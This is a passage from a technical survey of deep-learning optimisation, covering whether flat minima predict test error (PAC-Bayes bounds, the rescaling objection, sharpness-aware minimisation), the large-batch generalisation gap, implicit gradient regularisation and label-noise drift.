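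The paper proposes measuring the complexity of the attractor instead, with a quantity called the sharpness dimension. The attractor's dimension can be low even when runs separate quickly. Suppose the distance between two runs grows by 10 per cent per step in one direction and shrinks by 20 per cent per step in all the others. The runs soon become unrelated, but the Kaplan–Yorke formula from chaos theory gives the attractor a dimension of about 1.4, however many weights the network has.

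## Does the flatness of a solution predict its test error?

Large learning rates keep training from settling at sharp solutions. This lowered test error in some of the problems in the previous section and raised it in others. Many researchers still hold that flat solutions tend to generalise better than sharp ones, regardless of the training method. If they are right, sharpness links training speed to test error, because the learning rates that shorten training also rule out the solutions most likely to generalise badly.

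### Measures of flatness

Researchers measure flatness in several ways. Let H be the Hessian at a solution w.

- The largest eigenvalue of H is the sharpness of the earlier sections.
- The trace of H is the sum of its eigenvalues. If we add random noise of variance σ² to every weight, the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the trace.
- The worst-case measure is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of w. Close to a minimum it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.
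- The volume measure is the size of the connected region around w in which the loss stays within a small tolerance of its value at w.
- Scale-adjusted measures let each weight change only in proportion to its own size. For small changes, this amounts to multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before taking the largest eigenvalue or the trace.

Measures of flatness can rank the same two solutions differently. If the Hessian at one solution has a single eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, and the Hessian at another has a thousand eigenvalues of 1, the first solution is sharper by the largest eigenvalue but ten times flatter by the trace.

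### Why flat solutions might generalise

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that a flat solution takes fewer bits to write down than a sharp one. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1 and we accept a rise of 0.005 in the loss. If the curvature is 100, we must store the weight to within 0.01, which takes about 100 distinct values, or 6.6 bits. If the curvature is 1, we can store it to within 0.1, which takes about 10 values, or 3.3 bits. A code of B bits can describe at most 2ᴮ networks. If B is small compared with the number of training examples, any of these networks is unlikely to fit the training set by luck, so one that does fit it probably does well on new examples too. The argument works only if we choose the code before seeing the data.

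PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turns a similar idea into a bound. In a standard form, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples:

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

- P is the prior over the weights, which we choose before seeing the data.
- Q is a distribution that may depend on the data, such as the trained weights plus random noise. Both averages are over networks drawn from Q.
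- The average training error under Q stays low if the solution is flat, because noise in the weights then does little damage.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when Q is concentrated on weights that were improbable under P.
- The term ln(n/δ) is the price of the guarantee holding with high probability, and it is usually small.

If P is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ, and Q is the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Training loss stays low at a flat solution even when σ is large, and a large σ makes this term smaller.

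Suppose a network has 10,000 weights of typical size 1, so that ‖w‖² is 10,000, and trains on 50,000 examples, with δ = 0.05. If it tolerates noise of σ = 1, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root is 0.22. If it tolerates only σ = 0.5, the divergence is 20,000 and the square root is 0.45. With a million such weights and σ = 1, the square root is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Useful bounds for large networks therefore need a better prior, or a different amount of noise for each weight. The bound also depends on the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't show that flatness alone predicts test error, and it covers the average error of the noisy networks, not the error of w itself.

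### The rescaling objection

If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that most measures of flatness can change drastically without changing test error.

The loss L = (ab − 1)²/2 has the same symmetry. It is the loss for a model that predicts abx for an input x and trains on one example, x = 1 with label 1. Every point with ab = 1 fits this example perfectly, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The table compares two of these points.

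| Measure | (a, b) = (1, 1) | (a, b) = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss within distance 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0.125 |
| Scale-adjusted largest eigenvalue | 2 | 2 |

Both models predict x for every input x, so their test errors are identical. But gradient descent is stable near (1, 1) at learning rates up to 1, and near (10, 0.1) only up to 0.02. Two solutions can therefore generalise equally well even when their largest stable learning rates differ by a factor of fifty.

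The volume measure fails for a different reason. The strip of low loss around the curve ab = 1 is infinitely long and has infinite area, so by this measure every perfect fit is equally flat. Dinh and colleagues proved the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Rescaling a ReLU network can make a solution as sharp as we like, but in the example it cannot bring the sharpness below 2. The objection therefore refutes the claim that sharp solutions generalise badly, but not the claim that the flattest ones generalise well. Normalisation layers remove this lower limit for the weights that feed into them. Multiplying those weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged and divides the curvature in those weights by 100, so a large enough factor can make any solution look almost perfectly flat in them.

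The PAC-Bayes argument still holds, because it gives only an upper bound on test error. The bound is looser at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but the two points compute the same function, so the tighter bound applies to both.

Another reply is that ordinary training might never produce such lopsided weights. In the example, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it ends near (10, 0.1) only if a starts out much larger than b. We need experiments to find out whether sharpness predicts test error among the solutions that training does reach.

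### The largest eigenvalue in trained networks

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for ordinary changes to training that alter the largest Hessian eigenvalue and test accuracy independently. They mostly trained a VGG network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and stopped every run at 99 per cent training accuracy, so the networks fit the training data almost equally well.

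With batches of 100 images, larger learning rates led to flatter solutions and higher test accuracy, as the usual view predicts. With batches of 5,000, larger learning rates still led to flatter solutions, with a largest eigenvalue of about 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate. Some small-batch runs were much more accurate than large-batch runs with almost the same sharpness.

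They then raised the learning rate and the batch size in the same proportion, for example from batches of 100 at η = 0.005 to batches of 500 at η = 0.025. Test accuracy hardly differed between runs with the same ratio, but runs with the larger learning rate reached flatter solutions.

Dropout gave a similar result in a fully connected network trained on images of clothing. Switching off up to 20 per cent of the units improved accuracy slightly. Higher rates kept reducing sharpness but lowered accuracy. At a fixed learning rate, batch normalisation left sharpness nearly unchanged in most runs, but it lowered accuracy at small learning rates and raised it at large ones.

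These experiments show that the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects the learning rate. It predicts test accuracy when the learning rate affects accuracy, but not when another setting does. The experiments used small networks, and Kaur and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other measures, such as the trace.

### Scale-adjusted measures in modern networks

One fix is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling cannot change. The most successful measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues was of this kind, but the study covered only small convolutional networks.

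*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested scale-adjusted measures of sharpness on transformers and larger data sets. Its main measure is the largest rise in loss when each weight may change by a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2 per cent, averaged over groups of 256 training examples. One version also divides the network's outputs by their spread across the classes, because a classifier can otherwise look flatter merely because its outputs are larger and it is more confident.

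They distinguished two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis allows for the examples of Dinh and colleagues.

Their first collection was 56 vision transformers (transformers that classify images) trained on ImageNet with different regularisation. Test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. With normalised outputs, the measure differed between networks trained with dropout or a similar method and those trained without, but test error did not differ in the same way. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.

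The second collection was 72 classifiers based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. One was the starting model, and the other 71 were trained further on ImageNet with random settings. Sharpness did not indicate which classifiers were best on ImageNet itself, but the sharper ones consistently made fewer errors on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs of the same kinds of object. This is probably because a small learning rate leaves a classifier at a sharper solution and also preserves more of the pretrained features, which came from a much broader set of images.

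The models in these two collections differed in their training settings as well as their sharpness. The third collection consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and only the random seed varied. All had nearly the same error on ordinary test sentences, but their error on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. No correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04.

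The ImageNet networks had not reached zero training error, so part of their measured sharpness might come from the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness.

Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks clearly had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the main measure and −0.36 for the other. For the transformers, it was −0.68 when outputs were not normalised, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold often had the same test error. The flattest networks did not consistently have the lowest test error, so the results supported neither hypothesis.

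The correlation within groups of ResNets is the study's best evidence that flatness predicts test error. The learning rate also varied most cleanly in these groups, and the measure followed it closely in both kinds of network. The measure's failure across groups is a bigger problem for practical use than for the theory, because networks trained with different augmentation minimise different losses. An engineer predicting test error still needs a measure that works across such choices.

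### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple model to show why no single measure works everywhere. Each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, as in the diagonal networks of the earlier sections. Under simplifying assumptions, including uncorrelated features of equal size, a suitable scale adjustment turns the average-case measure into the ℓ1 norm of β and the worst-case measure into the largest absolute coefficient.

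The solutions β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have ℓ1 norms of 1 and 1.6, so the first is flatter on average. Their largest coefficients are 1 and 0.4, so the second is flatter in the worst case. The average-case measure is the better guide to test error if only a few features matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all features matter about equally.

The exact formulas assume that only one β fits the data perfectly, so they are a guide to overparametrised models but are not proven for them. In a test of 200 networks with 200 features, where the true rule used 10 per cent of the features, the adjusted trace had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. The average-case and worst-case measures sometimes moved in opposite directions.

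### Where flat solutions provably generalise

Flatness can reliably predict test error when it favours solutions that match the structure of the data. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* for several problems of recovering a hidden low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Their models have more weights than the problem needs, so many solutions fit the measurements perfectly. Under standard statistical assumptions, the flattest of these solutions, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, recover the hidden matrix exactly.

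The example with ab = 1 suggests why. Write a d × d matrix as W = UVᵀ and suppose first that the training data include every entry. With the loss ½‖UVᵀ − M‖², the trace at a perfect fit is

d(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

For a given W, the smallest possible value is 2d times the nuclear norm of W. This generalises the fact that a² + b² is at least 2 when ab = 1. Roughly the same relation holds when enough random measurements replace the individual entries, so the flattest perfect fit has close to the smallest nuclear norm. A small nuclear norm favours low rank, which the hidden matrix is assumed to have.

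The theorem covers robust principal component analysis (recovering a low-rank matrix when some entries are badly wrong), covariance estimation and networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For filling in a matrix's missing entries, Ding and colleagues proved only a weaker form of recovery, although their experiments suggest that exact recovery holds there too. When very few entries are known, the flattest solution may not be the best, since Arora, Hu and colleagues found that deep factorisations filled in the matrix more accurately than the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The theorem also does not show that training reaches the flattest solutions.

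### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness helps, an optimiser could aim for it directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to SAM. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound in which the worst case replaces the average over random noise:

test loss ≤ (largest training loss within distance ρ of w) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

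Here h is an increasing function, and the bound holds with high probability under some technical conditions. SAM minimises the first term and replaces the second with ordinary weight decay. Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each update uses two gradients. With g the gradient at the current weights,

ε = ρg/‖g‖

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. A ρ of 0.05 usually works well.

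Reducing sharpness can improve generalisation only when it also changes the function. For example, on the loss (ab − 1)²/2, gradient flow leaves the imbalance a² − b² unchanged, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shrinks it at a rate of about 2ρ² once the loss is small, and the weights move along the curve ab = 1 towards (1, 1). With perturbation radius ρ = 0.05 and learning rate η = 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 14,000 steps. If the weights start at (10, 0.1), the sharpness eventually falls from 100 to about 2, but the predictions and the test error stay the same.

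In real networks it often does, as Foret and colleagues found. The table gives test errors for some of their runs.

| Network and data | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, strong augmentation | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, strong augmentation | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels corrupted | 31.2% | 6.6% |
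| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels corrupted | 73.8% | 22.1% |

SAM trains more slowly than standard methods because each step needs two gradient computations. Foret and colleagues allowed for this in the CIFAR comparisons by letting the standard runs train for twice as many epochs if that helped. On ImageNet, SAM's advantage depended on the length of training. A ResNet-50 reached 22.5 per cent error after 100 epochs with SAM and 22.3 per cent after 200 ordinary epochs, which take about the same amount of computation. When both methods had twice as much computation, the error was 21.4 per cent with SAM and 22.3 per cent with standard training.

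SAM does find flatter solutions by the measure that motivated it. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after standard training and 1.0 after SAM. But two results fit the theory poorly. The bound uses a single worst-case perturbation of the weights for the whole training set, yet SAM generalised better when each step computed a separate perturbation ε for each small group of examples. Foret and colleagues also found that performance got worse when they restored the second-order terms that SAM omits, even though this brings the gradient closer to that of the stated objective.

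Kaur and colleagues found that SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue at every batch size, but in their VGG network without batch normalisation it improved accuracy only with small batches. With batches of 5,000, a larger ρ could lower accuracy slightly. In a VGG network with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, though they ran each setting only once.

### Equally flat solutions can differ completely

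The clearest evidence that SAM does more than reduce sharpness comes from Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In their task, each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace, which, according to existing theory, SAM reduces when the batch size is 1.

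For the squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is

(2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the prediction on example i with respect to the weights. If the hidden units have bias terms, a network that fits a label of ±1 must have a squared gradient of at least 2√31 on that example, so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3.

One network that reaches this minimum has four active units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, and is right on every possible input. Another has a separate unit for each training example, much like the memorising network of Liang and colleagues. It outputs zero on everything else, so it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Both networks have a trace of 22.3, so sharpness cannot distinguish the best of the networks that fit the training data perfectly from the worst.

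Small changes to the design altered this result:

| Network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Did the solution SAM found generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without bias terms, every unit's boundary passes through the origin, so each unit is active on a large share of inputs and can't single out one example. For these networks, Wen and colleagues proved that the error of the flattest fits shrinks in proportion to d/n, up to logarithms, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. A network in the lazy regime would need on the order of d² examples. The proof for batch normalisation needs a special condition on the training set, though SAM also succeeded on data that did not meet it.

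With bias terms, SAM, which seeks flat solutions, reached a much flatter one than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

Layer normalisation rescales the hidden units' outputs for each input. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest networks that fit the training data only memorise it, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Low sharpness cannot explain why SAM found this solution rather than a memorising one, and Wen and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their networks are small and their task is artificial, but a general theory that infers good generalisation from flatness alone would have to hold for them too.

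### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned, and that it can be a good or a bad sign. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions got sharper as the gap narrowed, so sharpness depends on the task even when generalisation is perfect.

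They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without regularisation, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of data. They measured the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the gradient of the loss with the weights, and relative flatness, which combines the weights of the last layer with the curvature in that layer. Rescaling the layers changes neither measure, and a higher value of either means a sharper solution. Each training accuracy in the table is the sum of the test accuracy and the generalisation gap.

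| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The networks with augmentation look far sharper and generalise far better, but they also fit the training images less closely. The unregularised network had a training loss of about 0.0001. At such a low loss the gradients are close to zero, which makes the Fisher–Rao norm close to zero too. Much of the hundredfold difference could therefore reflect how far training went rather than the kind of function the network learned.

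Comparing SAM with no regularisation is fairer, because both networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. SAM's solution was two to three times sharper by these measures, yet its test accuracy was seven points higher. This shows that SAM's success is weak evidence that flatness in general predicts test error. It doesn't contradict the drop in the largest eigenvalue that Foret and colleagues found, since the measures and the networks differ. Varying ρ gave no simple relation between sharpness and test accuracy. At ρ = 0.0025 the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than without SAM. At 0.25 it was much sharper and reached 83.5 per cent test accuracy. At 0.5 it was sharper still and test accuracy fell to 62.9 per cent, with training accuracy down to about 64 per cent.

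When Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283. However, they calculated it against the true labels, for which the networks trained on random labels are not at a minimum, so the large value mostly reflects the disagreement between the two sets of labels. Relative flatness avoids this problem, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss in the last layer does not depend on the labels, and it rose only from 34 to 47. By that measure, a network that had memorised random labels, and so could do no better than chance, was flatter than the network trained with SAM on true labels.

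### New measures and the role of confidence

Other researchers continue to look for a measure that works. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one and, in its full title, claims a strong correlation with generalisation. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapted relative flatness to convolutional networks and also report a strong correlation on standard image data sets. They derived an exact formula for the trace in the last convolutional layer, which avoids the usual random estimates. For one image it is

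trace = ‖φ‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the average of the features that enter the layer and pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j.

The sum in the formula shrinks as a network becomes more confident, even if its predicted class stays the same. If a network chooses between two classes and gives one a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18. At 0.999 it is 0.002, about 90 times smaller. Relative flatness multiplies by the size of the weights, but this offsets only part of the fall, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. These measures therefore depend on how long a network trained and how much regularisation limited its confidence. A strong correlation with test error within one family of networks may not hold across different training methods.

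The best recent evidence for a link between flatness and generalisation comes from a grokking experiment that directly manipulated flatness. Ting Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that relative flatness consistently predicted when networks began to generalise. According to Taleghani and colleagues, Han's group also trained networks with a penalty that pushed them away from flat solutions, and these networks took significantly longer to generalise. Pushing networks away from neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class converge on a single point, did not have this effect.

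This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished networks, because it changes flatness while the task stays the same. But relative flatness also depends on the size of the weights, and in grokking large weights alone can delay generalisation, so the penalty may have worked partly through its effect on weight size. The result is also compatible with the sharper, better-generalising networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, because one network can become flatter as it starts to generalise while a differently regularised network generalises better at a sharper solution.

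## Does the noise of small batches improve generalisation?

Many researchers believe that the randomness of SGD helps networks generalise. If they are right, large batches make training faster but increase test error, because they average the randomness away. The noise scale η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, roughly measures this randomness. When Kaur and colleagues raised the learning rate and the batch size in the same proportion, which keeps the noise scale constant, test accuracy hardly changed, although the solutions became flatter.

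The gradient on a mini-batch is the full gradient plus a random error. If Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient on one example and the full gradient, the error has variance of about Γ/B, as long as the batch size B is much smaller than the training set. Each step multiplies the error by the learning rate η, so it moves the weights at random with variance η²Γ/B. Training for a fixed time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) takes t/η steps, so the total variance of these random moves is tηΓ/B. This total depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

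### The large-batch gap

Large batches can shorten training because engineers can split them across many processors. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) studied the drawbacks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10 per cent of the training set, and continued every run until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent for every network and batch size. Their sharpness measure is the largest rise in the loss, as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss, when each weight w may change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1).

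| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
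| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In experiments by Keskar and colleagues, large batches lowered test accuracy by up to five points and led to much sharper minima. They suggest that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima and that large batches have too little noise to do so. Consistent with this, accuracy dropped only once the batch size passed a threshold, about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the speech network.

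However, the experiment changed the number of training steps as well as the noise. With 50,000 images, an epoch is about 195 steps at a batch size of 256 but only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, separated the two effects. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network) and changed the large-batch training in three stages. First they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which keeps the variance of each random move the same. Then they computed the batch normalisation statistics over small groups of 128 images (ghost batch normalisation). Finally they increased the number of epochs so that large-batch and small-batch runs took the same number of steps.

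| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With higher learning rate | With ghost batch normalisation | With equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

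The gap essentially disappeared in every network. In most of these runs the learning rate was 5.7 times higher and the batch 32 times larger, so the noise scale η/B was less than a fifth of its small-batch value. Reaching the same accuracy at a much lower noise scale is evidence that η/B alone does not determine generalisation.

Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, so their large-batch networks appeared fully trained. Hoffer and colleagues found that a plateau in the loss is a poor sign that training is complete. When they kept the learning rate high after accuracy on held-out images had levelled off, the later reduction in the learning rate improved accuracy more. During the high-rate phase, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Hoffer and colleagues argue that the weights therefore need many steps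 to reach wide minima, although this part of their argument is informal and assumes that wide minima generalise better.

Training for the same number of steps with a batch 32 times larger means processing 32 times as many images. This saves no computation, and it saves time only if enough processors share the work. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Priya Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps η/B fixed, and increased it gradually at the start of training, a technique known as warm-up. Hoffer and colleagues found that this proportional rule worked less well on CIFAR-10. Other researchers still found a gap after an extensive search for the best learning rate, so tuning closes much of the gap but not always all of it.

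### A penalty hidden in finite steps

Step size may also affect generalisation independently of noise. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, behaves as though the loss contained an extra penalty.

Start both gradient descent and gradient flow at w, and let the flow run for a time η, the length of one step. Gradient descent moves to

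w − η∇L

The gradient changes as the flow moves, so the flow ends at

w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³

where H is the Hessian. We can make the flow land where gradient descent does, up to order η³, by adding −½ηH∇L to its velocity. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is

dw/dt = −∇[L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²]

Gradient descent stays closer to gradient flow on a modified loss that penalises large gradients than to gradient flow on the original loss L. Barrett and Dherin call this implicit gradient regularisation.

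For the quadratic loss ½λw², the modified loss is ½λ(1 + ηλ/2)w². With ηλ = 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by e^(−0.2) = 0.8187 on the original loss and by e^(−0.22) = 0.8025 on the modified loss, so the modification removes about 87 per cent of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent.

The same example shows where the expansion fails. A flow that matched gradient descent exactly would have to shrink w at a rate, per step, of

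−ln(1 − ηλ) = ηλ + (ηλ)²/2 + (ηλ)³/3 + …

The penalty supplies only the second term of this series, which diverges once ηλ reaches 1, half the stability limit of 2. At ηλ = 1.5, gradient descent multiplies w by −0.5, whereas the corrected flow multiplies it by 0.07. No flow can reproduce the change of sign, because a continuous path would have to pass through the minimum, where the flow stops. The expansion therefore cannot describe how a network oscillates at the edge of stability, at least in its sharpest directions. Barrett and Dherin argue from their experiments that the expansion holds for much of the range of learning rates in common use, but most of the networks Cohen and colleagues trained reached the edge of stability.

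On a quadratic with a single minimum, the penalty only changes the speed. It can change the solution when there are many perfect fits. On the loss (ab − 1)²/2 from the previous section, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

Starting from (2, 0), gradient flow ends at a solution with sharpness 4.47. Gradient descent ends with sharpness 4.32 at η = 0.2 and 3.65 at η = 0.4, although the second rate is too large for the expansion to hold. All three models make the same predictions, so the lower sharpness does not improve test error here.

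In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to smaller gradients, flatter solutions and higher test accuracy. They compared the networks at the step where each one's test accuracy peaked. A larger learning rate can have other effects, so they also added the gradient penalty explicitly to the loss of a ResNet, which raised its accuracy. The penalty does not help training escape a local minimum, because every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Its effect therefore differs from the escape from sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues described.

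Rudoler and colleagues used the penalty as a test case for their method of recovering implicit penalties from training runs. They had to compare each step with gradient flow over the same time, because the step is itself −η∇L and comparing it with −η∇L would show no penalty. They could not approximate the flow with many small gradient steps, since those would introduce some of the same error. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam and RMSProp.

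### What mini-batches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the version for mini-batches. They assumed that SGD uses each example exactly once per epoch, as it usually does in practice. To first order in η, the steps of one epoch then add up to a single large full-batch step, whatever the order of the mini-batches, so the noise cancels out. The order matters only at second order. After averaging over all orders, they found that the mean of the weights follows gradient flow on

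L + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_k‖² over the mini-batches k)

For randomly chosen small batches, this is on average

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B)Γ

The last term contains the noise scale. It penalises differences among the examples' gradients and is zero for a full batch. If there are 50,000 examples and Γ is 1,000 times as large as ‖∇L‖², the last term is about 31 times the middle one at a batch size of 32, but less than a quarter of it at 4,096. This would explain why increasing η and B together preserves test accuracy until the batches become very large.

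Smith and colleagues tested the formula on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Without the explicit penalty, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, which was 16 times the rate that gave the highest training accuracy. They then trained at a rate of 2⁻⁹ and added the penalty to the loss, replacing η with an adjustable strength. Test accuracy improved, and the best strength was also 2⁻⁶. With the penalty, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy, so a large rate had lost most of its separate benefit for generalisation.

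The agreement is better than the theory justifies. The derivation assumes that η times the number of steps per epoch is small, but in the best run, with about 1,560 steps per epoch, this product was about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme. Their formula also describes only the average over runs.

They also tested the older view that noise alone is responsible. Their modified SGD takes n steps of size α on each mini-batch before moving to the next. To first order, it has the same noise as ordinary SGD with a learning rate of nα, but its implicit penalty is n times weaker. If noise alone were responsible, both methods should generalise equally well after the same number of epochs. With the best step size for each, a second Wide ResNet reached 93.5 per cent test accuracy with n = 1 and 88.8 per cent with n = 16, although the latter took 16 times as many steps. This is strong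 evidence that finite step size affects generalisation in this network, but it doesn't isolate the gradient penalty, because repeated steps on one mini-batch also lower the largest stable step size.

### Noise in the labels

When a network fits every example exactly under the squared error, the gradient on each example is zero. The mini-batch noise and both penalties then vanish, and SGD stops moving. Noise in the labels does not vanish. Suppose that at each step we add σ or −σ at random to the label of every example in the mini-batch before computing the gradient. The weights then keep jittering around the perfect fits, and Blanc and colleagues showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) that the jitter produces a steady drift. (An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is random motion with a constant pull back towards a centre.)

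Consider a direction in which the curvature is h. A step multiplies the displacement in that direction by (1 − ηh) and adds random noise with variance η²σ²h/B. The displacement settles at a variance of

(ησ²/B) / (2 − ηh)

For small η this is about ησ²/(2B), whatever the curvature. A displacement x adds ½hx² to the loss, so the jitter raises the average loss by about ησ²h/(4B) in each direction. Summed over all directions, this is

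(ησ²/4B) × trace of H

The training loss is constant along the set of perfect fits, but this extra loss varies, so the weights drift towards solutions with a smaller trace. Self-stabilisation at the edge of stability works similarly, except that the oscillation comes from steps that are too long rather than from noise.

The drift is slow. In the model with loss (ab − 1)²/2, label noise of size σ multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by about 1 − η²σ² per step once ab is close to 1, where η is the learning rate. With σ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, halving the imbalance from a starting point of (2, 0.5) takes about 27,000 steps. Halving the learning rate makes it take four times as many.

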